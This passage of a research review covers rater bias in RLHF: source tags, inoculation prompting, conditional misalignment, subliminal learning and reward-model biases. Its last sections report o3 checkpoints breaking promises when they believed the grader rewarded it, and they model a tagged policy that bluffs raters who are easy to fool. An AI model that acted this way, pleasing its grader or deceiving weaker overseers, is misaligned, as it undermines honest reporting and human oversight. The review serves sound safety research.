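It is less clear that more examples would make a warning effective. In a small test, Mayne and colleagues combined warning-labelled documents about many claims with documents that consistently described those claims as false. The results were mixed or negative, though the researchers think a larger attempt would be worthwhile.

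### Making the right attitude part of the training target

Penman (2026), in *Epistemic Goggles*, trained the model directly to treat the documents as fiction, rather than relying on the warning. The table shows how often an 8-billion-parameter model rejected the invented claims after this training. The first two columns cover claims from Mayne and colleagues, and the last two cover 24 invented novelists and 50 other invented subjects.

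| Training method | Sheeran | Dentist | Novelists | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents without warnings | 22% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Documents with warnings | 22% | 0% | 1% | 12% |
| In-context distillation | 95% | 100% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Goggles, "fiction" | 94% | 76% | 89% | 94% |
| Goggles, named source | 99% | 90% | 93% | 98% |

The top two rows confirm that warnings make little difference. In-context distillation adds a second loss, which pulls the model's answers towards those of a copy that has the warning in its prompt. It relies on models' ability to understand warnings in their prompts, and it requires new questions and answers for every subject.

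Goggles is a set of small networks that modify weight updates during fine-tuning. Penman trained them on about 4,000 invented subjects so that a model fine-tuned through them would treat the documents it was trained on as fiction. Penman then used them on new subjects. They stop working if the model's learning rate is lower than the one they were trained with.

The named-source version is most relevant to source tagging. In it, the model learned that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had planted the documents as a test. The model mentioned this mainly when asked whether the content was real, and never when asked neutral questions. So a model can learn both what a document contains and where it came from.

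But Penman's method needs a teacher that can already identify the documents as false. For biased feedback, the equivalent would be a model that can already predict how an unbiased rater would judge each answer. A developer who had such a model could use it to label the data.

### Would more varied data help?

Models correctly identify Harry Potter as fictional, even though their training data includes text that describes his life as real. That would be hard to explain if warnings failed this badly throughout pretraining. One possible explanation is that the web also contains plenty of text that discusses him as a character in a book, whereas the fine-tuning data contained only documents that presented the invented story as true, with warnings attached.

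Mayne and colleagues have some informal evidence for this answer. When half of the documents supported a claim and the other half contained sentences denying it, models' belief in the least plausible claims stayed near zero. They also ran some early tests on retracted papers, which often carry only a short notice. Models repeated a retracted paper's findings when asked about the topic, but reported the retraction when asked about the study.

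The type of warning might matter too. In one informal experiment, attributing a false story to a well-known fiction writer, or having a credible expert deny it, reduced the model's belief in the story much more than saying that the document was false. The experimenter suggested that this was because models had seen more text of this kind in pretraining. But the experiment tested only one claim. After criticism, the experimenter agreed that the result was largely due to differences in phrasing or to the model learning to reject that specific fact.

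### What this suggests for tagged feedback

None of these experiments used raters' judgements, so any lesson for feedback is an inference. Most likely, a tag that only marks a source as unreliable will have little effect, whereas a model benefits from using a tag that predicts how the labels differ. Shuffled labels predict nothing, which would explain why they had almost no effect in Harris and colleagues' arithmetic test and later political test.

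In the running example, the tag helps only if the labels come from both experts and the crowd. When experts supply a tenth of the labels, the average loss on the pair is 0.623 without the tag and 0.582 with it. If they supplied half, the losses would be 0.693 and 0.582, so the tag would reduce the loss by almost three times as much. But if every label came from the crowd, the loss would be 0.582 either way, and the model would gain nothing by using the tag, whether it read "crowdworker" or "warning: this rater likes long answers".

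It also follows that training on the two sources in separate phases is risky. In a phase with only crowd labels, the tag never varies, so the loss doesn't stop the model from learning the crowd's tastes as general facts about quality. Mixing the sources throughout training avoids this. The second stage of the experiment with random tags also mixed them, and the model retained what it had learned earlier about which tag to trust.

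A tag that makes a model discount a source may also make it lose useful information from that source. Krasheninnikov and colleagues used tags that marked whole statements as true or false, but the crowdworkers in the running example are wrong only about length. A model that discounted their labels enough to prefer A would also learn much less from them about quality.

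## Does unwanted behaviour stay behind the tag it was trained with?

In the running example, the developer wants the model to favour long answers only when the crowdworker tag is present. Experiments with a related method suggest that a model can mostly avoid showing an unwanted trait in ordinary use, when the trait's tag is absent, but that prompts resembling the tag can bring the trait back.

Inoculation prompting adds a request for the unwanted trait to the training prompts and leaves it out at deployment. The request acts as a tag that explains the unwanted part of the data. Unlike a rater tag, which identifies the source of the feedback, the request specifies the trait itself, so the developer has to know what the trait is before training.

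### How asking for a trait can prevent it

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, illustrate the method by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and entirely in capitals. They wanted the model to learn the capitals but not the Spanish, so they put a system prompt before every example saying that the model always speaks Spanish. When they removed the prompt after fine-tuning, the model answered in English and still often used capitals. When they trained with a prompt about capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish with ordinary lettering.

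In a second test, half the answers were in Spanish and half in French, and only the Spanish ones came with a prompt. The model learned to answer in French. This test is closer to tagged feedback because the wanted and unwanted behaviour came from different examples.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the prompt works by making the trait less surprising, so training has less to change. Suppose a model gives long answers 30% of the time, and an instruction to write at length raises this to 95%. When a training example has a long answer, the part of the loss due to its length is −ln 0.30 = 1.20 without the instruction and −ln 0.95 = 0.05 with it. Training with the instruction should therefore do little to make the model's answers longer in general, but the model can still learn whatever else the example contains.

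If this is right, the best prompts should be those that already produce the trait before training. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, tested this in five cases. In four of them, prompts that elicited the trait more strongly tended to prevent it better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. The fifth case fits less well, because the prompts drew no cheating from a base model, which had not been trained to follow instructions, yet still reduced cheating after fine-tuning. Perhaps the model learned to follow the instruction during fine-tuning.

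The explanation also accounts for the failure of meaningless tags. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned models on insecure code with a random string as the prompt, and again with a placebo that resembled a working prompt but didn't mention flaws in the code. Neither prevented the unwanted behaviour. Random tags did work in Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiments, where they varied between examples and predicted which definitions were true. Tan and colleagues used the same string for every example, so the model couldn't use it to tell examples apart.

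Training can give a name the meaning it needs to work as an inoculation prompt, though not reliably. Tan and colleagues first taught a small Qwen model to write in capitals when its prompt called it Alice and in Spanish when its prompt called it Bob. They then used each name as an inoculation prompt while training on capitalised Spanish. "Bob" worked about as well as an explicit statement about Spanish, but "Alice" had a weaker effect than an explicit statement about capitals. A rater tag such as "crowdworker 12" would have to get its meaning from training in much the same way.

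### What inoculation prevents

One experiment by Wichers and colleagues tested something close to a rater bias. They trained a model to predict restaurant review scores on reviews selected so that those mentioning ambience always had high scores and all others had low ones. In the test data, the relationship was reversed. Telling the model during training that reviews mentioning ambience get higher scores recovered most of the accuracy lost to the false pattern. Specific instructions worked better than vague ones, and those that named the wrong feature worked much worse. In the running example, the equivalent would be to tell the model during training that longer answers get higher ratings.

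The method also reduced cheating on coding problems and, with most of the prompts tried, toxicity in replies to forum posts. Applying it to data that lacked the unwanted trait did not harm performance, although the method made one model worse at following instructions.

Results on sycophancy are less convincing. Wichers and colleagues trained a small model on conversations in which the user gave a correct answer to a maths problem and the model praised it. Without inoculation, the model also learned to confirm wrong answers. Most prompts stating that the user was right reduced this, but changing one verb in one of them removed much of its effect. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* (2026) rebuilt the task to rule out shortcuts and found that inoculation rarely led the model to make a genuine correction, which requires more than not confirming the wrong answer.

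Most later work concerns emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in unrelated situations. Models fine-tuned to write insecure code, for example, may praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice. Tan and colleagues found that a single system prompt describing the model as malicious greatly reduced this effect on three datasets, one of which contained only odd tastes in art and music. In *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining*, strong inoculation prompts lowered the rate of misaligned answers from about 7% to 0.2–0.3% in models with 6.9 billion parameters.

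### The trait can return under related prompts

The low rates above come from tests without the training prompt. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) also tested inoculated models under other prompts. The title is their term for misalignment that appears only when a prompt contains cues related to the training data.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched the biography of Adolf Hitler, mixed with about 3,000 ordinary examples. The questions for those 90 answers shared an unusual formatting instruction, which all the tests below also included. The researchers trained ten models with an inoculation prompt about role-play, then asked each model its name and a set of general questions.

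| Model and test prompt | Claims to be Hitler | Misaligned answers to general questions |
|---|---|---|
| No inoculation | 31% | 11% |
| Inoculated, no system prompt | At most 1% in seven of ten runs | 6% |
| Inoculated, training prompt restored | Nearly 100% | 13% |

Inoculation therefore suppressed the persona in most runs, but the training prompt brought it out more often than in a model trained without inoculation. The effect on general misalignment was much smaller.

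The persona also came back under prompts that had a similar meaning to the training prompt, asked for the opposite, or merely shared a few words with it. The results varied widely between training runs. Under one harmless prompt about role-play, some models never claimed to be Hitler and others did so up to 90% of the time. A differently worded inoculation prompt suppressed the persona in every run, and only prompts very close to it brought the persona back.

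Models inoculated against insecure code had a similar problem. Some gave misaligned answers under system prompts that asked only for honesty or truthfulness. The original model and a model trained on secure code did not give such answers under the same prompts.

*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) offers a partial explanation. Prompts that restored more of the trait produced internal activations closer to those from the training prompt. This similarity predicted a prompt's effect better than comparisons of the text alone, so a developer who looks only for similar wording could miss some prompts that restore the trait.

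A model can also learn such a condition when nobody has added a tag. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversations. The model gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on standard questions, but 22.3% of the time when a system prompt asked for answers in a code-like format. The format had become a tag for the insecure code, and typos in crowdworkers' prompts could likewise become a tag for the crowdworkers' preference for long answers.

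### Does it matter who wrote the training answers?

The models in these experiments trained on text they had not written. Reinforcement learning usually trains a model on text the model wrote itself, so Dubiński and colleagues tested whether training on its own outputs makes a difference, using deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions. The inoculation prompt told the model to get trivia wrong and to handle everything else truthfully and helpfully.

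After training on another model's wrong answers, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to 21.6% of general questions under the training prompt. The rate was 11.6% when it trained on its own wrong answers, and misalignment disappeared under the related prompts that were tested. Even the lower rate is striking, because the training prompt asked for helpful answers to these questions. In a similar test, a DeepSeek model benefited considerably from training on its own outputs, but a Qwen model did not.

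Written reasoning in the training data helped too. After training on answers that another model had written without reasoning, a DeepSeek model gave misaligned answers 18.4% of the time under the training prompt. The rate was 6.3% when the other model had reasoned first but the researchers removed the reasoning, and 3.1% when they left it in. Most of the improvement therefore didn't depend on the content of the reasoning.

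These results may help explain why Anthropic has had more success with inoculation. According to Dubiński and colleagues, the company reported a 75–90% reduction in emergent misalignment when it used the method in reinforcement learning, and has begun using it to train Claude. Its models reasoned in writing and trained on their own outputs. But the company measured the reduction without the training prompt, so the figure does not show how much misalignment would return if the prompt were used again.

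### Is the model just reacting to a different prompt?

A model may behave differently at deployment simply because its prompt has changed. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, argue that this explains part of inoculation's apparent success. If every training example has the same prompt, wanted traits can become tied to the prompt along with unwanted ones. Varying the prompt's wording between examples restored the wanted trait at deployment but also brought back more of the unwanted one.

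This can't be the whole explanation, because prompts that asked for the trait did better than placebo prompts in both Tan and colleagues' experiments and *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining*. But it does mean a fair test has to measure what the model has learned as well as which unwanted behaviour it has avoided. A tagged policy that gave short answers under the expert tag but had lost the crowd's knowledge of good writing would be a poor result.

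### Showing the model clean examples

The most direct repair is to show the model how to behave when the tag is absent. Ordinary inoculation puts the same prompt on every example, so the model never sees the wanted behaviour without it. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, propose a method called stratified inoculation for data in which most examples show both wanted and unwanted traits:

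1. Pick out a small set of examples that are almost certainly free of the unwanted trait. In the main tests, these made up 5% of the data.
2. Repeat them until they fill a quarter of the training run.
3. Give them varied prompts, including neutral ones, unrelated statements, requests for the opposite of the trait and instructions to reject the inoculation prompt.
4. Put the inoculation prompt on everything else.

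The researchers compared this with ordinary inoculation on six pairs of traits. The unwanted traits included sycophancy, poetic style and dangerous medical advice. In all six cases, the unwanted trait leaked less under prompts that didn't ask for it, and on average the models kept more of the wanted trait. Repeating the clean examples while leaving the inoculation prompt on them helped less, so part of the improvement came from varying the prompts. Average leakage was still higher than after training on clean examples alone, but the clean-only training used 20 times as many different clean examples.

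Leakage rose substantially when examples with the unwanted trait were put in the clean set by mistake, but hardly changed when clean examples were mistakenly given the inoculation prompt. When a developer is unsure whether an example has the trait, it is therefore safer to give it the prompt. The researchers chose which examples to misclassify at random, whereas a real classifier might repeatedly miss the same subtle form of a trait.

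The unwanted trait still appeared when a prompt asked for it. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), models trained with stratified inoculation gave misaligned answers 12–32% of the time when a user typed the English description from training. Replacing that description with a specially trained token reduced the rate to at most 8%. When users typed no description, the two methods produced misaligned answers at similar rates. But with the token, one of the three model families lost part of the wanted trait, and the token method failed on two tasks outside emergent misalignment.

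*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) describes a different approach, in which the developer restores the training prompt after inoculation and trains the model to answer as it would without the prompt. This would suit a crowdworker tag that nobody intends to use at deployment.

### Replacing the prompt with a removable part

Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, replace the inoculation prompt with an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to a model. They train this adapter on separate data that show only the unwanted trait, then freeze it and train a second adapter on the mixed data while the first is attached. The first adapter already supplies the unwanted trait, so training puts less pressure on the second to learn it. At deployment, they remove the first adapter and keep the second.

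The adapter contains no statement about the situation or what is allowed, which supports the view that inoculation works by leaving the model less to learn. A random adapter had almost no effect, and an adapter trained on an irrelevant trait did worse than one trained on the relevant trait. Adapters also worked on traits that a prompt could not reliably elicit, such as hate speech from a model trained to refuse it.

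In three tests where related prompts could still trigger the unwanted trait after ordinary inoculation, the researchers detected no new leakage from the basic adapter method. An automated search for harmful prompts didn't find any either. However, models retained less of the wanted trait than with inoculation prompting. Versions that learned when to apply the adapter retained more of it but leaked in some tests. Across all nine set-ups, the results were too uncertain to say how much better adapters are than the alternatives.

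To use this method on the running example, a developer would need data that show the crowd's taste for length without anything useful about quality. Padded versions of ordinary answers might work. Training the first adapter on the crowd's labels would also teach it what the crowd knows about quality, so training would then push the second adapter less to learn it.

### Teaching the tag's meaning in advance

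A new token has no everyday meaning that an ordinary prompt could evoke by accident. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) tried to give such a token a meaning during midtraining, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. They trained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents about AI systems that behave badly in a special mode marked by the token and behave normally otherwise. They then fine-tuned the model on risky medical, financial and sports advice, with the token in the system prompt.

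The table shows the share of misaligned responses afterwards. None of the test prompts contained the token, but the related prompts described the model as being in a similar special mode.

| Training and test prompt | Risky advice | Other misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| No midtraining, ordinary prompt | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| Midtraining, ordinary prompt | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Midtraining, three related prompts | 0.38–0.51 | 0.27–0.37 |

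The model without midtraining was fine-tuned with the same system prompts, but for that model the token was an unexplained string and had no protective effect. This again suggests that a tag used on every example needs a meaning. Midtraining more than halved both rates, but one related prompt raised the midtrained model's rate of risky advice from 0.21 to 0.51, about as high as without midtraining. The related prompts had produced almost no misalignment before fine-tuning on risky advice, so their wording alone did not cause the increase.

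Ordinary inoculation prompting prevented risky advice better than midtraining did and was about as good on the other tests. Midtraining was also hard to tune. It gave no consistent benefit to a 30-billion-parameter model and helped a 550-billion-parameter model mainly on the broader tests. For the 120-billion-parameter model, 300 million tokens of documents worked best, and with 1.8 billion tokens misalignment rose again, though it stayed below the level without midtraining. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that negation neglect might explain this rise, because the documents describe a lot of bad behaviour and the model may learn the behaviour better than the condition attached to it.

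### Why does inoculation work when warnings fail?

Inoculation's partial success seems to conflict with negation neglect, where models came to believe false claims despite repeated warnings. In both cases, the developer adds text that should change how the model interprets the training data. In a forum post, *we should study the analogy between inoculation prompting* (2026), Vladimir Ivanov argues that both failures may be the same phenomenon, and notes that this makes their different success rates puzzling.

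One reply is that negation neglect concerns whether a model learns the content it trains on, while inoculation concerns whether that content spreads to new situations. A model trained on insecure code with an inoculation prompt could learn to write insecure code as well as a model trained without the prompt, but not become malicious elsewhere. Tan and colleagues' results fit this account, since their inoculated models still showed the narrow behaviour from training even when the inoculation prompt was absent.

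But inoculation can also suppress the trained behaviour itself, as it did with Spanish, coding shortcuts and risky advice. Tan and colleagues suggest their models may have kept the narrow behaviour because the prompt described general malice instead of the specific fault. So the effect may depend more on what the prompt describes than on whether the behaviour is narrow or broad.

How much the added text lowers the training loss could explain both findings. A request for long answers makes a long answer easier to predict, while a warning barely helps the model predict a false story. Nobody has tested this comparison directly. The contrast may also be smaller than it appears from the headline results, since Ivanov notes that both effects are often partial, at roughly 20–80%.

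### What carries over to rater tags

Even partial leakage would matter for tagged feedback. If a quarter of the crowd's 2-unit length bonus for B leaks into the expert tag, A's lead falls from 1 unit to 0.5. At β = 5, the policy would then write B 7.6% of the time instead of 0.7%. If more than half of the bonus leaks, B ranks first.

Rater tags have an advantage over ordinary inoculation because the training data include examples under the expert tag, which show the model what to do when the crowdworker tag is absent. This resembles stratified inoculation, with the experts' judgements as the clean set. Dymkiewicz and colleagues' results suggest that it would help to repeat those judgements, vary the wording of the expert tag and keep doubtful labels out of the expert set. None of this would remove a preference for longer answers that the experts share with the crowdworkers.

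The wording of the tags could matter too. Tags as similar as "rated by an expert" and "rated by a crowdworker" share the kind of wording that revived traits in Dubiński and colleagues' experiments. Telling the deployed model not to judge like a crowdworker might also backfire, since prompts that asked for the opposite of a trait sometimes brought it back. Training on examples with the expert tag should reduce both risks, but nobody appears to have tested this with real raters.

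Most of these studies used harmful or conspicuous traits, so the results may not transfer to mild rater biases. Dubiński and colleagues suspect that inoculation works worse when a model already associates the trained behaviour strongly with misalignment. A bias towards long answers has no such association, so it might leak less. But a small leak would also be harder to notice, because an answer that is 10% too long looks normal on its own, whereas a judge can identify one that recommends dangerous medical treatment. A developer could detect such a leak by running the policy under the expert tag on prompts typical of each source and comparing its answer lengths with those of a policy trained only on expert judgements.

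## Which biases get through even when every label is tagged?

Some biases would still reach the policy even if every label had an accurate tag, the model used the tags, and biases learned under one tag didn't affect its behavior under others. Every source may share a bias, or a rater may judge differently late in a stressful shift. The base model, or the answers that raters compare, can introduce a bias that no rater has. A policy given the rater's identity may also learn to produce answers that rater favors instead of good answers.

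### When every source has the same taste

Labels alone can't reveal a bias that all sources share, so researchers look for it with edited answers. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested five features: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They had a language model rewrite an answer to add one feature, then rewrite the result to remove it, so that both versions in each pair were rewrites. People judged 100 pairs for each feature, and the researchers compared the majority verdicts with the choices of four reward models trained on the same public preference data.

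The reward models disagreed with people on 39.4% of pairs, and on more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness. The training data partly explain this. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, when only one answer used list formatting, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. Reward models can turn a slight preference, like the one for jargon, into a strong one. On the edited pairs, the features correlated on average at +0.36 with the models' choices and −0.12 with people's.

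Bharadwaj and colleagues did not separate the training data by source, so it isn't clear whether every source was biased in the same direction. If they all were, a tagged model would learn that bias under every tag.

List formatting also shows a weakness in using people's preferences as the standard. The reward models disagreed with people on only 12.6% of those pairs, because people liked lists too. If that preference is a mistake, measuring disagreement with people won't detect it.

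### Removing a bias that the developer can name

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to train the biases out with counterfactual data augmentation. They took comparisons in which neither answer had the feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, and kept the original winner. Suppose the winner is 1 unit better, and padding the loser adds a length bonus of 2 units. The reward model ranks the padded pair wrongly, so training on the pair pushes the bonus down.

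Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The gap between how often models and people chose the edited answer fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. The paper's introduction gives these reductions as 6.9% and 10.6%, but they are percentage points. In relative terms, disagreement fell by about a sixth and the gap by half. The average also hides large differences between features:

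| Feature | Change in disagreement with people (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 |
| List formatting | +4.7 |

The added pairs always penalise the feature, even when the model doesn't over-reward it. Before this training, the reward models chose sycophantic answers less often than people did and chose lists about as often, so penalising these two features overcorrected. Length bias, the running example, barely improved.

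Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, remove a bias from a finished reward model instead. For length, they collected short and long correct answers to the same maths questions and averaged the model's internal activations for each group. The difference between the averages gives a "length direction", p, which they scale to length 1. For a new answer with activations h, the model computes its reward from

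h − (p · h) p,

which has no component along p.

An unbiased reward model should prefer a correct answer to a wrong one equally often whether the correct answer is short or long. An older model favoured long answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data to prevent that, sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. Removing the length direction reduced both biases. When five reward models each chose among 64 answers to new prompts, the average strength of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.10 to 0.04. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, fell slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%.

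The method also reduced an unfair penalty on answers that express uncertainty, but it failed on sycophancy. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question that the reward models could otherwise get right, the models favoured agreeing with the user 24–63% of the time. Fein and colleagues could not reduce this without causing other problems, such as making the models less likely to agree with users who were right.

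Both methods require the developer to name the bias and decide what an unbiased judgement would look like, which is easier for maths answers than for essays.

Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, describe a causal method that can in theory find biases nobody has named. They treat a text as the product of hidden factors and prove that, under certain assumptions, a model can use rater identities to recover the factors that every labeller uses and discard the rest. But the proof assumes that the labellers share no spurious factor, so it doesn't cover biases they have in common.

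Their experiments test another version, in which the developer supplies the biased feature and the method keeps only information that is independent of it. With small models and planted biases, accuracy under the worst test conditions rose from 47% to 63% for sycophancy and from 31% to 60% for a false link between colour and positive shoe reviews. Random scoring got 49% on both, so these reward models are still weak. Applied to length, the method would also discard any part of quality that correlates with length.

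### When a rater's judgement changes during the work

A tag for one person, such as "crowdworker 12", stays the same even if that person's judgement changes. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that stressful conditions or long exposure to distressing material may change what raters reward. For instance, strained raters might come to prefer answers that offer immediate and unconditional emotional validation. The paper plans an audit to test this hypothesis, but nobody has measured the effect in preference data.

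An example shows why rater strain could matter. Suppose raters normally choose the validating answer half the time, strain raises this by 15 percentage points, and a fifth of the labels come from strained raters. The pooled rate rises to 53%, which a reward model fits with a score difference of 0.12 between the two answers. At β = 5, a policy that was equally likely to write either answer would then write the validating one 65% of the time.

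More labels collected under the same conditions would not remove the shift. If raters who share an employer and a schedule are strained at the same time, their labels also contain less information than the same number of independent labels. In one of Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's illustrations, 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. Testing the reward model on held-out labels from the same people would not reveal the shift, because those labels have it too.

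The evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, not from people who compare chatbot answers. The most direct test would check whether a rater's preference for validation grows with exposure to distressing content, but that requires private records. The proposed public pilot would measure the emotional style of three versions of one open model on 200 prompts. This would test whether the measurements work, but couldn't establish that raters' states caused any difference between the versions.

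A more detailed tag might help. A developer could add session length, breaks and the recent share of distressing prompts, which the audit plan uses as stand-ins for a rater's state. After training, the developer could ask the model to judge as a rater would at the start of a session. Nobody appears to have tried this. It assumes that rested raters judge better, and it requires rested and strained raters to judge similar prompts.

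### When the bias comes from the base model

A reward model usually starts as a language model, and it keeps some of that model's biases. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, scored every token in a reward model's vocabulary as a one-word answer to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. In earlier work, some of the same researchers found that a reward model built on Google's Gemma gave its top scores to variants of "Love". One built on Meta's Llama scored "Freedom" highest, although the same developer trained both on the same preferences.

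The pattern held across ten leading reward models. Those built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement higher, and those built on Gemma ranked words about relationships higher. The original language models' word probabilities differed in the same way before any preference training.

Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from two small base models, using identical data and settings. The gap between the reward models was widest at the start and narrowed only during roughly the first third of training. More data helped, and overcoming the gap seemed to take about 100,000 comparisons. But reward models built on a third base model, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000. Another team's models showed a large gap after more than 630,000, possibly because that team's training method preserves more of the base model.

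Neither love nor freedom is a wrong answer, but no rater chose this difference. Preference data probably contain little evidence on such questions, so the trained model keeps the base model's leanings, and switching from the crowd tag to the expert tag may not change them. This is also a reason not to train only on a small trusted set, since the base model has more influence when there are fewer labels.

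Christian and colleagues tested only one remedy, more preference data. A developer could also use the same labels to train reward models on several base models, then check where the reward models disagree. Probes look less promising, because Fein and colleagues consider one bias they found too entangled with content for a simple probe to remove. In their study, reward models favoured or penalised text that resembled a particular language model's writing. The correlations averaged about 0.1 but reached 0.2–0.4 for some language models.

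### When better answers carry the bias

A policy can become biased even if every rater is unbiased. In RLHF, raters usually compare answers written by the model in training. If its better answers share an unwanted feature, raters who choose on quality will keep choosing answers that have it. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) demonstrate this in *Alignment Tampering* with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. They fine-tuned it so that, when a prompt contained the words "can you", about half of its answers were good and mentioned "AI", while the rest were poor and did not mention it.

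GPT-4.1 ranked the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. When two answers had similar content, it chose the one without the keyword "AI" 79.4% of the time. Yet in 41% of the resulting pairs only the chosen answer mentioned "AI", while in 0.12% only the rejected answer did. A survey of human raters gave similar results. Training on these preferences raised the share of answers that mentioned "AI" from 19% to 100%.

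Source tags don't help here, because experts and crowdworkers would make the same choices and both would be right. Better reward models don't necessarily help either. Hahm and colleagues used four outside reward models that preferred answers without the keyword to pick the best of several answers from the policy. The bias still increased, because the good answers were the ones that contained the keyword.

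Even a weak link between quality and bias can amplify the bias. When the biased answers were only slightly better, picking the best of 16 raised their share from 11% to 33%. When quality was about equal, the share did not rise. A reward model also amplified the bias when the telltale pairs made up just 5% of an otherwise ordinary dataset.

Hahm and colleagues also trained policies with three reward models designed to resist misleading features. The ones that limited the bias also limited the gain in quality:

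| Reward model | Highest share of biased answers | Win rate against the starting policy |
|---|---|---|
| WARM | 100% | Above 90% |
| RRM | 67% | 70% |
| InfoRM | 59% | 64% |

Retraining the reward model on fresh answers suppressed the bias by the fifth round, but quality then improved more slowly too.

The researchers created the link on purpose, and it is not known whether it arises in ordinary training. Breaking the link would be a more direct remedy. Counterfactual pairs could teach the reward model that the keyword adds nothing, but no reward model can select a good answer that lacks the keyword if the policy never writes one. The developer would probably need to add such answers from people or other models. Hahm and colleagues tested neither idea.

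### Can a trait pass through unrelated data?

Subliminal learning is the transfer of a trait through seemingly unrelated data. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) describes a standard test. Researchers train a teacher model to prefer a certain animal, have it generate sequences of numbers, filter them, and train a student model on what remains. They then check whether the student is more likely than a matched control to name that animal.

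Judgements can carry traits too. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026) found that biased AI judges passed traits to neutral students through preference labels alone, though it leaves larger models and pairings of different model types to future work. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a judge's scores also pass on traits. In its basic set-up, the student writes lists of invented words or numbers, and the judge scores them. The judge is a copy of the student's base model, with a prompt saying that it loves a particular animal, such as elephants. A second run uses a judge told that it loves a different animal, and comparing the two runs separates the effect of the judge's trait from other effects of training.

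*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) used data closer to ordinary feedback. It selected real comparisons from a public preference dataset, based on how a biasing prompt shifted a teacher model's outputs. Several different student models became more sycophantic or misaligned when trained on these comparisons than when trained on a random selection.

Evidence about human raters is limited. One small, informal experiment trained half-billion-parameter models on neutral conversations rated by people in the United States, the United Kingdom, Chile or Mexico, with about 600 comparisons per country. The models did not reliably move towards their own raters' national opinions on unrelated survey questions. With so little data and such small models, a weak effect could easily have gone unnoticed.

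The laboratory results suggest that if a developer treats an AI judge as the trusted source, the policy could acquire the judge's traits even when the judge's tag is accurate and its labels look harmless. SALVE, the method from the study of selected comparisons, can detect such traits but does not remove them. It searches for a system prompt that makes the preference data as easy as possible for the model to fit, and the resulting prompt can describe the hidden trait in words. With source tags, a developer could run this search on each source separately.

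### When the policy learns to please the rater

A tagged policy earns high rewards by giving each rater what that rater likes. It could do this by learning what a good answer is and how each rater's preferences differ from that, or it could learn the simpler rule of working out who is judging and pleasing them. Both policies would behave alike in training.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call the second tendency reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They measure it by changing what a model believes about its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs. They fine-tune two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy learns that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while the company's leaders want honesty, and the other learns the reverse. If the copies behave differently, the difference shows whether the model follows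 the grader or the leaders. Describing only what the grader rewards would give ambiguous results, because a well-meaning model might assume that users want the same thing.

The Apollo Research and OpenAI team applied the method to checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish a coding task.

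| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

A second test of honesty gave a similar pattern. Training that rewarded cheating also increased the tendency to follow the grader's believed preference. On a neutral choice of coding style, believing that the grader preferred one style shifted the choices of an ordinary gpt-oss-120b model by 33 percentage points and those of a version trained to cheat by 86. The results apply only to the kinds of task tested, and the o3 checkpoints were not released products.

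None of these models had rater tags, but a tag would let a reward-seeking policy identify which raters are easier to fool. Suppose a policy can bluff instead of doing a calculation, and that a bluff gains 1 unit of reward if the rater misses it and loses 3 if the rater catches it. Crowdworkers catch 20% of bluffs and experts catch 90%. If crowdworkers judge nine tenths of the answers and experts judge the rest, an untagged policy loses 0.08 units per bluff on average, so training discourages bluffing. With tags, a bluff gains an average of 0.2 units under the crowd tag and loses 2.6 under the expert tag, so the policy learns to bluff when it expects a crowdworker to judge the answer.

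Under the expert tag, this policy looks honest. It may still bluff there if the behaviour carries over from other tags, or if it treats the tag as unreliable and predicts that an ordinary user will read the answer. Experts also miss some bluffs, and a reward-seeking policy would have an incentive to find those.

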